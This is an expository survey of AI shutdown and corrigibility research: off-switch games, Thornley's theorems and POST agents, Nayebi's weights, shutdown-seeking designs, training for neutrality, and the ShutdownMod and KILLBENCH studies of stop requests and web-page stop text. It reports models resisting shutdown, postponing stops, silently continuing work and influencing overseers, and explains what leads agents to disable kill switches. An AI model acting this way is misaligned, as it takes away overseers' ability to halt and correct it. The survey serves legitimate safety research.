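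Suppose a programming error leaves the robot certain that its action is good, and the human would mistakenly stop a good action with probability e. The robot expects a payoff of 10 from acting and 10 − 10e from waiting, so it will bypass the switch if e is above zero. If the human presses the switch, the robot concludes that the human has made a mistake, because it gives zero probability to the action being bad and no evidence can raise that. A kill switch should protect people from programming errors, but here the same error can cause the AI both to misbehave and to disable the switch.

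One design keeps the robot uncertain about the human's utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that if the human is fallible, a robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents this uncertainty, though that is not always sufficient. This requirement limits how the AI can be built, since they say that standard neural networks, which predict a single value, don't represent this uncertainty.

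Benavoli and colleagues find a related problem in how developers train language models. Annotators usually have to say which of two answers is better, even if they can't compare them. A rational annotator might then pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, which would look irrational to the system. A system that was certain what people wanted would take this apparent irrationality as a reason to evade supervision. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting annotators say that two answers are incomparable.

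Uncertainty helps only if the robot treats the truth as a serious possibility, and nobody can check this in advance for every situation. Carey preferred guarantees that depend on something smaller than the robot's whole set of beliefs, such as one small verified module working correctly. *Human Control* (2023), which he wrote with Everitt, requires obedience directly instead of deriving it from the robot's beliefs. The arrangement benefits people on average if they also order a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and if shutting down at the outset does no net harm.

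### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley asks which ordinary-looking features of an agent are enough to make it interfere with its shutdown button, so that a designer knows which of them to remove.

The first of his theorems connects preferences to actions. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and each choice affects only the chance of a press. Thornley makes six assumptions:

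- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- Moving probability between two prospects that it considers equally good makes no difference to it.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
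- It prefers a higher chance of a prospect that it prefers.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press of the shutdown button if it prefers to stay on, and to cause one if it prefers to be off. For example, suppose it values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 0. If the chance of a press is 50 per cent when it leaves the button alone and 10 per cent when it interferes, its expected value is 5 for leaving the button alone and 9 for interfering.

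Thornley's next theorem shows why it is difficult to design a useful agent that has no preference about the button. He imagines an agent that discovers facts and might shut down early or late. To do its job, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. Suppose it is indifferent between five facts with an early shutdown and three with a late one. It prefers four facts to three with a late shutdown, so it must also prefer four facts with a late shutdown to five with an early one. If it can discover zero to five facts in each case, there are 36 ways to pair an early-shutdown outcome with a late one, and the agent can be indifferent between the two outcomes in at most six of those pairs. In the other 30, it has a reason to influence the button.

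In the remaining theorem, Thornley proves that an agent with even minimal patience will sometimes accept less now in order to manipulate the button later, and that more patient agents will give up more. So the time and energy it takes to disable a button, which the agent could spend on its task, won't always deter it from interfering.

Suppose an agent earns 6 at each step and expects to be shut down after two steps, for a total of 12. If it spends the first step disabling the shutdown button, it earns nothing in that step and 6 in each of the next four, for a total of 24. A perfectly patient agent will disable the button. An agent that halves the value of each successive step will not, because it values accepting shutdown at 9 and disabling the button at about 5.6. But an agent that impatient would also neglect any work that took long to pay off.

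Most of the assumptions are hard to give up. For example, an agent that couldn't think one step ahead would be useless. The most obvious assumption to drop is that the agent doesn't mind manipulating the button, since developers could train it to dislike doing so. Thornley doubts that this would give real assurance, because "manipulating the button" is a complicated concept and developers can't yet tell whether a trained dislike is general and strong enough to hold in every likely situation.

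Thorstad thinks this assumption is less natural than it looks once people can ask the agent to stop. An urgent request is evidence that continuing might be disastrous, and an agent that respects people's wishes will distinguish between touching the button before and after the request. He argues that Thornley must also assume that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. This shifts the burden of proof to Thornley, but an engineer could not rely on Thorstad's argument because it assumes that the agent's beliefs and values are roughly right, and Carey warned that they might not be in a faulty system.

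### Preferences only between futures of equal length

The proof about the fact-finding agent also assumes that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), drops this assumption. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent prefers finding five facts to finding four if both trajectories are the same length. It has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

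A preferential gap, Thornley's term for being unable to rank two options, differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs should prefer whichever one paid an extra pound a year, but someone who can't rank them may still have no preference. A POST agent has such a gap between any short future and any long one, so adding a fact to either does not create a preference.

The agent must also know how to act when it isn't sure how long it will run. Thornley shows that POST, together with some other conditions, leads it to consider how well each action would do at each length and to ignore how likely the lengths are. Suppose it can leave the button alone or pay a small cost to block it:

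| | Result if shut down early | Result if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Block the button | 4 | 9 | 99% |

An ordinary agent would block the button, because it would expect 8.95 from blocking it and 7.5 from leaving it alone. The POST agent leaves the button alone because that gives a better result at either trajectory length. The loss from interfering is enough to deter the POST agent, though it did not deter Thornley's patient agents.

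The protection has limits. The agent has no reason to avoid blocking the button if doing so doesn't worsen its results. It may also take an action that makes shutdown harder, such as copying itself to faster servers, if the action improves its results no matter how long it runs before shutdown.

Thorstad mainly objects that such agents perform worse. He discusses work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who train agents to choose at random between shorter and longer games while collecting as many coins as possible in each. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press a button that prolongs the game and collect two. If it chooses each length half the time, it averages 1.5 coins instead of 2. If the long game offered 100 coins, it would average 50.5 and miss nearly half. The agent would still get a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, which compares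 the coins it collects with the most it could collect at each length.

Thorstad calls this a "safety tax", meaning performance sacrificed for safety. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because an agent that would do anything for 100 coins would disable its shutdown button to get them. But an agent designed to accept shutdown also ignores harmless ways of running longer, and whether that is acceptable depends on the job.

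### Putting shutdown above every task

Benavoli and colleagues explain why no fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown command is always large enough to outweigh what an agent could gain by disobeying. Suppose the bonus is worth 100 and disobeying lets the agent complete further tasks worth 8 each. The agent obeys if there are 12 tasks, worth 96 in total, but disobeys if there are 13, worth 104. Since the number of tasks may be arbitrarily large, the bonus would have to be too. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 8 is no greater than infinity plus 5, so an agent choosing between tasks worth 8 and 5 would no longer prefer the better task.

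One solution is a lexicographic ranking, in which the agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the shutdown command and considers tasks only to break ties. No number of tasks can then outweigh the command, and the agent can still choose sensibly between tasks. If the human has instead told the agent to keep running, shutting down ranks lower.

Benavoli and colleagues warn that an agent may not learn this ranking from examples. If the training data omitted the human's order in each case, the agent would learn to favour whichever state, on or off, was more common in the examples. They therefore suggest building in the top level and having the agent learn only the preferences about tasks.

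Strict priority has a drawback when outcomes are uncertain, as they point out. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive. They think "shut down when told" mostly avoids this problem because the command is clear. But in their model, the agent can simply choose whether to comply. A real agent might always be able to raise its chance of complying a little, perhaps by checking the button's wiring once more, and under a strict ranking it would never start its work.

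Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses finite weights instead. His agent adds up five separate components, in decreasing order of weight:

1. deference, which means proposing an action and waiting for approval;
2. keeping the off switch accessible;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding changes that are hard to reverse;
5. ordinary usefulness.

Acting without approval lowers the deference score from +1 to −1. To make this a net loss for the agent, Nayebi requires α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅, where αᵢ is the weight of component i and B is the most the task can be worth. With weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 and B = 1, the agent loses 20 by bypassing approval. It could gain at most 12 by lying, 5 by ignoring reversibility and 2 from the task, for a total of 19.

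This doesn't contradict Benavoli and colleagues, because Nayebi assumes that the task's value has a limit. If the agent had ten tasks each worth up to 1, the limit B would be 10, and deference would need a weight above 18.5. The designer has to know the limit before choosing the weights.

Nayebi proves that his agent always waits for approval, whatever the human and the AI each know, so it avoids the problem with private information in the off-switch game. It also largely avoids Carey's problem, because the agent gets credit for waiting whether or not it thinks the human is right. However, someone has to approve every action.

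Nayebi also shows that if the agent's learned utility and its planning are slightly wrong, the chance of a safety failure in a single round is at most proportional to the size of the errors. But the bound for the learned utility depends on the largest error in any possible situation, not the average, and a neural network may be accurate on every test yet badly wrong in a situation nobody tested. He also proves that if attackers have modified the agent, as they could with an open-weight model, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever stop being corrigible, although checks over a limited period are feasible.

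### Giving the AI the goal of being shut down

Some researchers go further and make shutdown the agent's most preferred outcome. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 example by Martin and colleagues, in which an agent gets a negative reward in every state except shutdown, where it gets zero. If the agent understands its surroundings, it will shut itself down as soon as it can, so it would never resist a kill switch but also wouldn't do any work.

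To make an AI that wants to be shut down useful, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, propose putting a barrier between the AI and its goal. For example, developers could lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer the AI access to it in exchange for completing tasks. If the AI learns to hack, it can open the safe itself, and it will shut down instead of using its new skill on people. The barrier thus acts as a tripwire that, unlike a switch a person must press, would work even if nobody noticed the danger.

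Conitzer suggests placing the AI in a sandbox, an enclosure that restricts what a program can reach, inside a second sandbox. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, with the shutdown button just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. Any dangerous ability should give the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, a single visit to a certain public website might release the AI, so that it would shut down as soon as it gained unrestricted access to the web. Until it can reach the button, the AI pursues a secondary goal of being helpful.

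Soares and colleagues had objected that an AI with such a goal would manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that if it succeeds, the AI merely shuts down. This is too optimistic if the easiest way to get people to switch off an AI is to do something frightening. Conitzer lists other ways for the design to fail:

- The AI might shut itself down by destroying much else, or create other AIs first to make sure that it stays off.
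- It might delay its shutdown while it changes the world to improve its chances.
- Its operators might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox, until the AI could do serious harm before reaching the button.
- People might come to depend on the AI, only for it to find a way out one day.

Although its goal is simple, the design also requires detailed knowledge of the particular AI. Someone has to list the AI's dangerous abilities and build an exit for each that is easier than using the ability to cause harm. A list made for a language model, with abilities such as solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, would not suit a warehouse robot.

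### Planning as if the button did nothing

Koen Holtman designs stop mechanisms meant to work with any learning method. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), he develops Armstrong's correction into a safety layer around the agent's existing utility function, and proves that the layer works in a large class of simulated worlds. His proof excludes "hostile" worlds, where outside forces are strong enough to break the layer.

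His *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) separates what the agent learns from how it plans. It works in three steps:

1. A learning system, of whatever kind, builds a model of the world from the agent's experience.
2. The designer's software makes a second version that differs in a chosen way. For a stop button, it could be a world in which pressing the button has no effect on the agent.
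3. The agent finds the best action in the altered world and carries it out in the real one.

The agent gains nothing in the altered world by preventing a button press, so it doesn't waste effort trying. If somebody presses the real button, the real agent stops. But like Q-learning, the method leaves the agent unprepared for a shutdown.

Holtman's agent stops at any press, even if a falling rock causes it. The off-switch robot can learn from a press only if it knows that a person pressed the button. Holtman would rather accept an occasional accidental stop than trust a learned system to tell people from rocks in an emergency. His approach therefore needs less knowledge of people, but the designer must find the button in the learned model and change its effects. This is easy if the model has a labelled variable for the button, but in a large neural network that information may be spread over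 millions of weights.

### What the designs assume about the agent

Each design depends on being able to set or change some part of the agent:

| Design | What the agent must have | What the designer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | A utility function that determines its actions, and a correct representation of the button | Write the function and the correction term |
| Off-switch game | The goal of serving people, with uncertainty about what they want | Make sure its beliefs don't rule out the truth |
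| Thornley's proposal | Stable preferences that depend on the time until shutdown | Train preferential gaps and check that they last |
| Benavoli and colleagues' ranking | A top level for shutdown commands | Build this level in, separate from what the agent learns |
| Nayebi's components | Five separate scores and a limit on the value of its task | Fix the weights and keep every score accurate |
| Shutdown as a goal | A wish to be shut down that outweighs its other aims | Install the goal and build suitable barriers |
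| Holtman's planning method | A world model separate from the planner | Find the button in the model and edit its effects |

The theorems don't depend on architecture. An agent that behaves as Thornley's assumptions require will interfere with its shutdown button whether or not it is a neural network. The positive results are equally general, since any agent with the right preferences will leave the button alone. But they don't provide a way to give an agent those preferences. Thornley expects a solution to consist of conditions on preferences, a proof that these conditions are enough, and a method for training agents to satisfy them. The training method, at least, will depend on the kind of AI.

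Developers influence a language model's behaviour through training and written instructions, and can't enter a utility function or a ranking directly into its code. Conitzer notes that a goal in a prompt is only one of the things that shape a model's output. If its training has taught it to complete every objective, a model told to prioritise shutdown over helping might postpone the shutdown until it has finished helping. A learning robot with a separate planner and a labelled stop signal would suit Holtman's or Nayebi's design better, although further learning might change its preferences.

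The designs have more trouble with open-weight models, whose owners can train the preferences away. In a group of agents, it isn't enough for every member to accept shutdown if one of them has started a helper that doesn't. Nayebi extends his guarantee to agents that create other agents, but the agents on several cloud services may come from different developers, who would all have to adopt the design.

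An agent may be willing to shut down but unable to. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt represent the decision to obey and the shutdown as separate events, because an agent that has created uncontrollable helpers can obey the command without ending what it started. Their model also allows for a command that shuts the agent down directly, regardless of its preferences. Such a command needs hardware or software that the operator can reach.

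## Whether trained language models obey a stop signal

In ordinary software, a programmer can write, label and check a single instruction that makes the program accept shutdown. A trained language model has no such instruction, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights that training adjusts together until the outputs improve. None of these weights is labelled as a preference about shutdown, so a developer who wanted to install Thornley's or Nayebi's design would not know which ones to change.

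Some learning agents are simple enough that a person can find and edit the part that controls a particular behaviour. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose whole policy was a table. Each row gave the chance of moving in each direction in one situation on a small grid. Anyone could have changed how an agent behaved next to a button by editing the row for that square. In a large network, the weights that affect the response to a stop signal also affect everything else the model does. Developers therefore have to train the model to obey the signal, test whether it does, and repeat both steps for the next model.

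### Rewarding an agent for having no preference

Thornley's proposal requires an agent with no preference between running for a shorter or longer time. To make this trainable, Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and it lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses A and sometimes B. The definition applies to any system that makes choices, whatever its architecture.

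Their agents play the same kind of coin game as those in Thorstad's objection, with a button that makes the game longer. If the most valuable coin is within reach only in the longer game, ordinary training produces an agent that always presses the button. Thornley and colleagues instead have the agent play the same game many times, and they pay it less for a game length that it has already chosen often:

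reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collected, and m is the highest value it could have collected in a game of that length. The current game is number i, a is the number of earlier games with the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Dividing by m makes a perfect short game worth as much as a perfect long one, and the other factor rewards varying the length. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that has just played ten long games gets a reward of 0.59 for another perfect long game and 1.69 for a perfect short one. Over 32 perfect games, always choosing the long version earns about 15.9 in total, while choosing at random earns about 32.7 on average. The agent must not be able to tell which of the 32 games it is playing, or it could alternate between the lengths instead of choosing at random.

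This reward doesn't suit every learning algorithm. Thornley and colleagues note that standard versions of methods like Q-learning, which estimate the value of each action, cannot learn to choose at random, so they used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong's safe interruptibility works with Q-learning but not with policy gradients. Which of the two safeguards a developer can use therefore depends partly on the learning algorithm.

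### From small grids to language models

The table-based agents learned what the reward was meant to teach, but each of them only had to master a single grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 with designs they had never seen. They gave each network two scores:

- **Usefulness** is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the game length it has chosen.
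- **Neutrality** is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the chance of each game length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even chance and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one.

On the new grids, networks trained with the new reward scored 0.75 for neutrality using PPO and 0.77 using A2C, both standard algorithms. Networks trained with an ordinary reward scored zero. An agent that chose one game length about 79 per cent of the time would score 0.75. A2C had learned to disable the off switch in the 2017 gridworld, but with the new reward it no longer settled on the longer game.

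The new reward also raised usefulness to 0.74, compared with 0.67 for ordinary PPO and 0.64 for ordinary A2C. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this, and they suspect that acting at random kept the networks from memorising the training grids. The ordinary agents did better on those grids.

They then described similar games in words to Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight language model, and asked it to choose among five options. They trained one version of the model with an ordinary reward and another with the new reward. The version with the ordinary reward pressed the button and took the more valuable coin in all 1,000 test cases. The version with the new reward chose the best long game 436 times and the best short game 564 times, and never chose a worse option. In another 100 prompts, the model could get a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer, but this would reduce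 oversight. The version trained with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the version trained with the new reward.

The 47 per cent is hard to interpret, because a model that had just learned to choose at random would also end up near 50. Thornley and colleagues anticipated the worry that an agent trained this way would resist shutdown at random. They answer that in the real world an agent can usually change only the odds of a longer run, and Thornley's theory predicts that it won't give up anything to change them.

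*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a larger study posted in June 2026, tested this prediction. The team trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 prompts about choosing between short and long runs. They then gave the models 500 prompts of a kind not used in training. In each, the model could make a longer run more likely, which raised its expected score but lowered its score at any given length. An agent that fitted the theory would always decline to do so.

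| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

Random choice can't explain these results, since it would have pushed the Llama model's 42 per cent up towards 50. But the effect is incomplete, and its size in practice depends on the software that runs the model. Software that always takes the most likely answer would almost never get the wrong one from either model. Many programs instead draw answers in proportion to their probabilities, to make the output more varied, and these would still get the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases.

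The two models learned slightly different things. In one set of control prompts, the theory allows influencing shutdown because it improved the score at every length. The trained Qwen model favoured doing so there, but the trained Llama model did not, as if it had learned to leave shutdown alone in general. That might be welcome in a safety device, but it was not the aim of the training. Both models are transformers with about eight billion weights and were trained the same way, so knowing the architecture and training method was not enough to predict the result.

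All of these tests ask a model to pick an option in a described situation, and nothing actually shuts down. They also don't cover agents that create helpers. A reply under the June post concedes that the training doesn't guarantee an agent won't create helpers if they would improve the results at every length. It argues that an exact copy would share the original's neutrality, and that producing a helper without that neutrality would probably take a training process, which people would notice more easily.

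### How current models respond to a request to stop

Companies have not said that they train their models this way, so the relevant evidence for existing systems is how models respond to a stop request after ordinary training. In some tests, frontier models have interfered with shutdown despite instructions to allow it. Thorstad is cautious about this evidence because researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. But an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording.

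Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested simpler requests. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off, inserted a request to stop, and observed what the model did next. The recordings covered 50 programming tasks, 50 command-line tasks, and 50 real sessions between developers and a coding agent. With six wordings of the request, ten cut-off points and seven models, they ran 63,000 tests.

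A model that receives a stop request has to judge whether the request is genuine, since attackers also plant instructions in what an agent reads. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the model check a cryptographic signature showing whether the request came from the trusted operator. The model could then stop, postpone the stop or refuse. They counted postponing, refusing or continuing to work as non-compliance.

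With the check available, non-compliance was 0.8 per cent on the programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on the command line and 1.4 per cent in the real sessions. They also ran a smaller set of tests without the check and, separately, hid stop requests in files and search results, where an agent ought to ignore them. On the command-line tasks, the models compared as follows:

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
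|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature check, there is a trade-off between obedience and security. Gemini nearly always stopped for a genuine request, but it also stopped for most of the planted ones, so anyone who could get text into its files could usually halt it. Qwen ignored every planted request, but it also ignored almost half of the genuine ones. The signature check made most models far more obedient, and Fable 5's non-compliance fell from 23 per cent to zero. The agent program performs the check, so a developer can add it to any model without retraining.

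In the real sessions, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came even after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. The reasons given were often that the task came first or was nearly finished. When a request gave a shrinking budget as the reason for stopping, Kimi K3 treated it as a deadline and hurried to complete the repair. On the two sets of benchmark tasks, most non-compliant models issued the next command without stating a refusal, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

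The failure rates also varied with the type of task and the timing of the request. Qwen failed to stop 0.9 per cent of the time on programming tasks but 11.7 per cent on the command line. On the command line, it failed to stop for 21.6 per cent of requests that arrived in the first tenth of the recording and 2.9 per cent of those in the last tenth, mainly because it more often treated early requests as suspicious. A model's good score on one kind of work is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

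These figures may overstate the models' compliance, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Biyani and colleagues used two other language models as judges, and both could easily tell that the benchmark recordings were tests. The real sessions were harder to recognise as tests. The method also can't detect an agent that prevents the stop request from being sent. Because the test blocked all commands, answering "stop" did not end any process.

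### Text in a web page as a kill switch

The owner of a website under attack by a stranger's agent can't add a signature check to the agent, as its operator could. KILLBENCH, the set of tests Lee and colleagues built for their external kill switches, measures whether text on a page can stop such an agent. Whoever adds the text doesn't need to know which model the agent uses.

KILLBENCH contains 550 harmful tasks, such as collecting personal details or probing a site for weaknesses, and 250 harmless ones. The harmful tasks take place on seven purpose-built websites, and the stop text appears on the second page that the agent visits. Lee and colleagues tried four configurations of agent:

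- an ordinary agent that reads the text of web pages;
- the same kind of agent with standing instructions to disregard stop signals on a page;
- an agent that also processes images of the page;
- an agent running an open-weight model from which somebody has removed the safety training.

The first three configurations each ran on four models, GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6, and the last used a modified version of Qwen3.5.

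There were also four kinds of text: a direct command to halt, a legal notice about computer misuse, a string of characters that an optimisation program had tuned on one other model, and AutoGuard. AutoGuard came from an automated search for text that would lead a model to conclude that its task was illegitimate. None of the models used in that search were in the final tests.

Lee and colleagues' main measure, the conditional halt rate, excludes agents that refused a harmful task before they reached the text. If 20 agents out of 100 refuse by themselves and 60 of the remaining 80 stop as soon as they see the text, the rate is 60 ÷ 80, or 75 per cent. Agents that carried on for a while before stopping do not count as halted.

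| Text on the page | Average conditional halt rate, harmful tasks | Success on harmless tasks (GPT-5.2 only) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.66% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.00% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.80% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.60% |
| Tuned string | 3.7% | 48.39% |

The best text thus stopped fewer than half of the agents that read it. Some results were well above the averages, and AutoGuard halted 98 per cent of the image-reading agents that ran on Grok-4.3. It also worked to some extent on models that were not used to develop it. The tuned string worked badly on models other than the one it was tuned for, but that was not its only weakness. It still halted only 14 per cent of agents when Lee and colleagues tested it on the model and page format it was tuned for.

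A more serious problem is that these texts also stop agents doing harmless tasks. With a direct command on the page, agents completed fewer than 1 per cent of such tasks, so a site that used one would also block the assistants its customers send to shop or book tickets. AutoGuard was more selective but still cut the success rate on harmless tasks by almost three-quarters. Lee and colleagues suggest placing such texts only where the most harm is possible, for example on payment pages or where a visitor can export data in bulk. This would limit the disruption, but on those pages the text could still stop an accountant's agent as well as a thief's.

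### How much of the difference is architecture

Averaged over all four texts, the conditional halt rate ranged from 8.9 per cent for Gemma4 to 46.2 per cent for GPT-5.2. The average rate varied much less by kind of harmful task, from 26.4 to 34.9 per cent. KILLBENCH can't establish that a stop signal has to match the architecture, because the models also come from different companies, which trained them on different data and taught them different rules about what to refuse.

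Two of the comparisons suggest that differences other than architecture matter a good deal. When Lee and colleagues told agents running on Grok-4.3 to disregard stop signals, the share that AutoGuard halted fell from 71 to 31 per cent, although the network was unchanged. The legal notice halted 73 per cent of ordinary agents running on GPT-5.2 but just 0.16 per cent of those running on the model without safety training, presumably because such a notice works only on a model trained to comply with the law. AutoGuard still halted 39 per cent of the agents without safety training. No experiment in KILLBENCH changed the architecture while keeping the training the same.

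The comparison between models is also weaker because they behaved differently without any stop text. Agents running on GPT-5.2 completed only 38 per cent of the harmful tasks, while those running on Gemma4 completed 99.5 per cent. GPT-5.2 already tended to refuse, so some of the stops credited to the text might have happened anyway. There is some indication of this in the agents' written reasoning, where the share of ordinary agents halted by AutoGuard that mentioned the text as the reason ranged from 20 to 94 per cent, depending on the model.

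Each combination of agent, model and text was also run only once, because repeat runs would have cost too much. Small differences, such as the 0.8 points between AutoGuard and the direct command, therefore mean little. The gap between 8.9 and 46.2 per cent is too large and too consistent across the texts to dismiss on those grounds.

In practice, the halt rates would probably be lower. To measure compliance alone, Lee and colleagues made sure that every agent that reached the second page received the text. On the open web, an agent might never visit the right page, or its program might shorten the page and lose the text. If half of the agents saw AutoGuard's text and 47.1 per cent of those stopped, about 24 per cent would stop overall. Someone trying to evade the switch could also write an agent program that removes such texts before the model reads them. A website's owner can instead close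 the agent's account or cut its connection, which works whether or not the model complies.

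## Deciding when to stop

An operator who feels uneasy about an AI can halt it without knowing how it works or being able to say what it has done wrong. But people are slow, need sleep, and can't follow hundreds of agents at once, so a kill switch may also need an automatic trigger. The obvious trigger would be a program that detects when an AI is about to cause harm.

### Whether a program can recognise every harmful program

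*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that a perfect detector is impossible. It considers a control program that disables an AI if running it would harm people and otherwise lets it run. The control program relies on a test called Harm, which must always give the right answer within a finite time, for any program and any input.

Anyone who had such a test could also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever:

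1. Take any program, T, and suppose somebody wants to know whether it will ever finish.
2. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anybody, and then does something that certainly harms people.
3. The new program harms people only if T finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. Give the new program to Harm. If the answer is "harmful", T finishes. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
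5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) shows more directly how such a test fails. Suppose somebody has a program that can tell whether any AI will ever produce a forbidden output. A programmer could then write an AI that runs this test on its own code and produces a forbidden output if the verdict is "safe", but only permitted ones if the verdict is "unsafe". The test would be wrong about this AI whichever verdict it gave.

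These proofs concern all possible programs, most of which are not intelligent. To apply the result to a superintelligent AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the AI could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. Predicting what the AI will do would then require predicting what every program will do.

### What the proof leaves possible

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that engineers don't need to judge every possible program. It compares the result to one in mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have similarly verified particular operating systems, and they could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

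Alfonseca and colleagues had already partly answered this by saying that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't be so restricted. Agents that write and run their own code already come close to the machine Alfonseca and colleagues assume. CSER is right about the logic, but its solution doesn't provide one trigger for every AI. If engineers can check only AIs built to be checkable, the trigger depends on the architecture. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build the guarantee into the architecture instead of testing an arbitrary AI afterwards.

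Another reply is that real computers have limited memory, and so a limited number of possible states. Such a computer must eventually finish or repeat itself, and in principle somebody could check every state. Melo and colleagues accept this but don't think it helps much. A single megabit of memory has 2 to the power of a million possible states, and the computer doing the checking would have to be much bigger than the one it checked. They suggest 2⁸⁰ as a manageable number of cases. Ten characters of ordinary text take 80 bits, so checking a language model's response to every possible ten-character message would already reach that limit.

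The proof also doesn't rule out an overly cautious test. Suppose the test runs a copy of the program in a perfect simulation for a million steps. It allows the program if the copy finishes without harming anyone and stops it otherwise. This test always gives an answer and never lets a harmful program through, but it also stops every harmless program that needs more than a million steps. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate tests are possible, with an error rate that can be made arbitrarily small but not zero.

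A filter can avoid prediction. In a design by Melo and colleagues, a judging program checks each output after the model produces it and replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless standard one. This works for any model that is certain to finish computing its output. The hard part is writing the judging program, which requires a definition of harm precise enough for a computer to apply.

A timer that cuts an AI's power at six o'clock doesn't need a definition of harm. It also predicts nothing, so the impossibility proof by Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't apply to it. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, 2021) says that such proofs don't apply to safeguards in an AI's environment, because they assume that the safeguards are in the AI's code and that somebody has to predict the AI's behaviour. The paper is right about prediction, but the safeguard's location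 makes no difference, since Alfonseca's control program is also separate from the AI. The timer will stop a harmless AI as readily as a dangerous one, and it won't prevent any harm done before six.

### What each trigger needs to know

Triggers that distinguish better between harmful and harmless activity generally need more information about the AI or its work:

| Trigger | What somebody must know | How it can fail |
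|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | When the run began | The harm comes before the deadline |
| Missing human approval | Who may approve, and how to reach them | The approver renews permission without looking |
| Computing used | How many steps or operations the system has performed | A short run does the harm |
| Observed actions | Which tools the system can use, and which actions are dangerous | The system does harm in a way nobody has listed |
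| Measured capability | Which abilities are dangerous, and how to test for them | Nobody tests for the ability that matters |
| Internal activity | The model's internal numbers, and what they look like when it misbehaves | The model misbehaves in a new way, or further training changes the numbers |

Any trigger could also stop harmless work. Triggers based on time or approval can be used with any kind of AI, if somebody can enforce them. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy suggest dead man's switches that activate if no humans are around any more or if anyone tampers with the mechanism. These switches are meant to prevent an AI from escaping shutdown by killing or bribing the people in charge of them.

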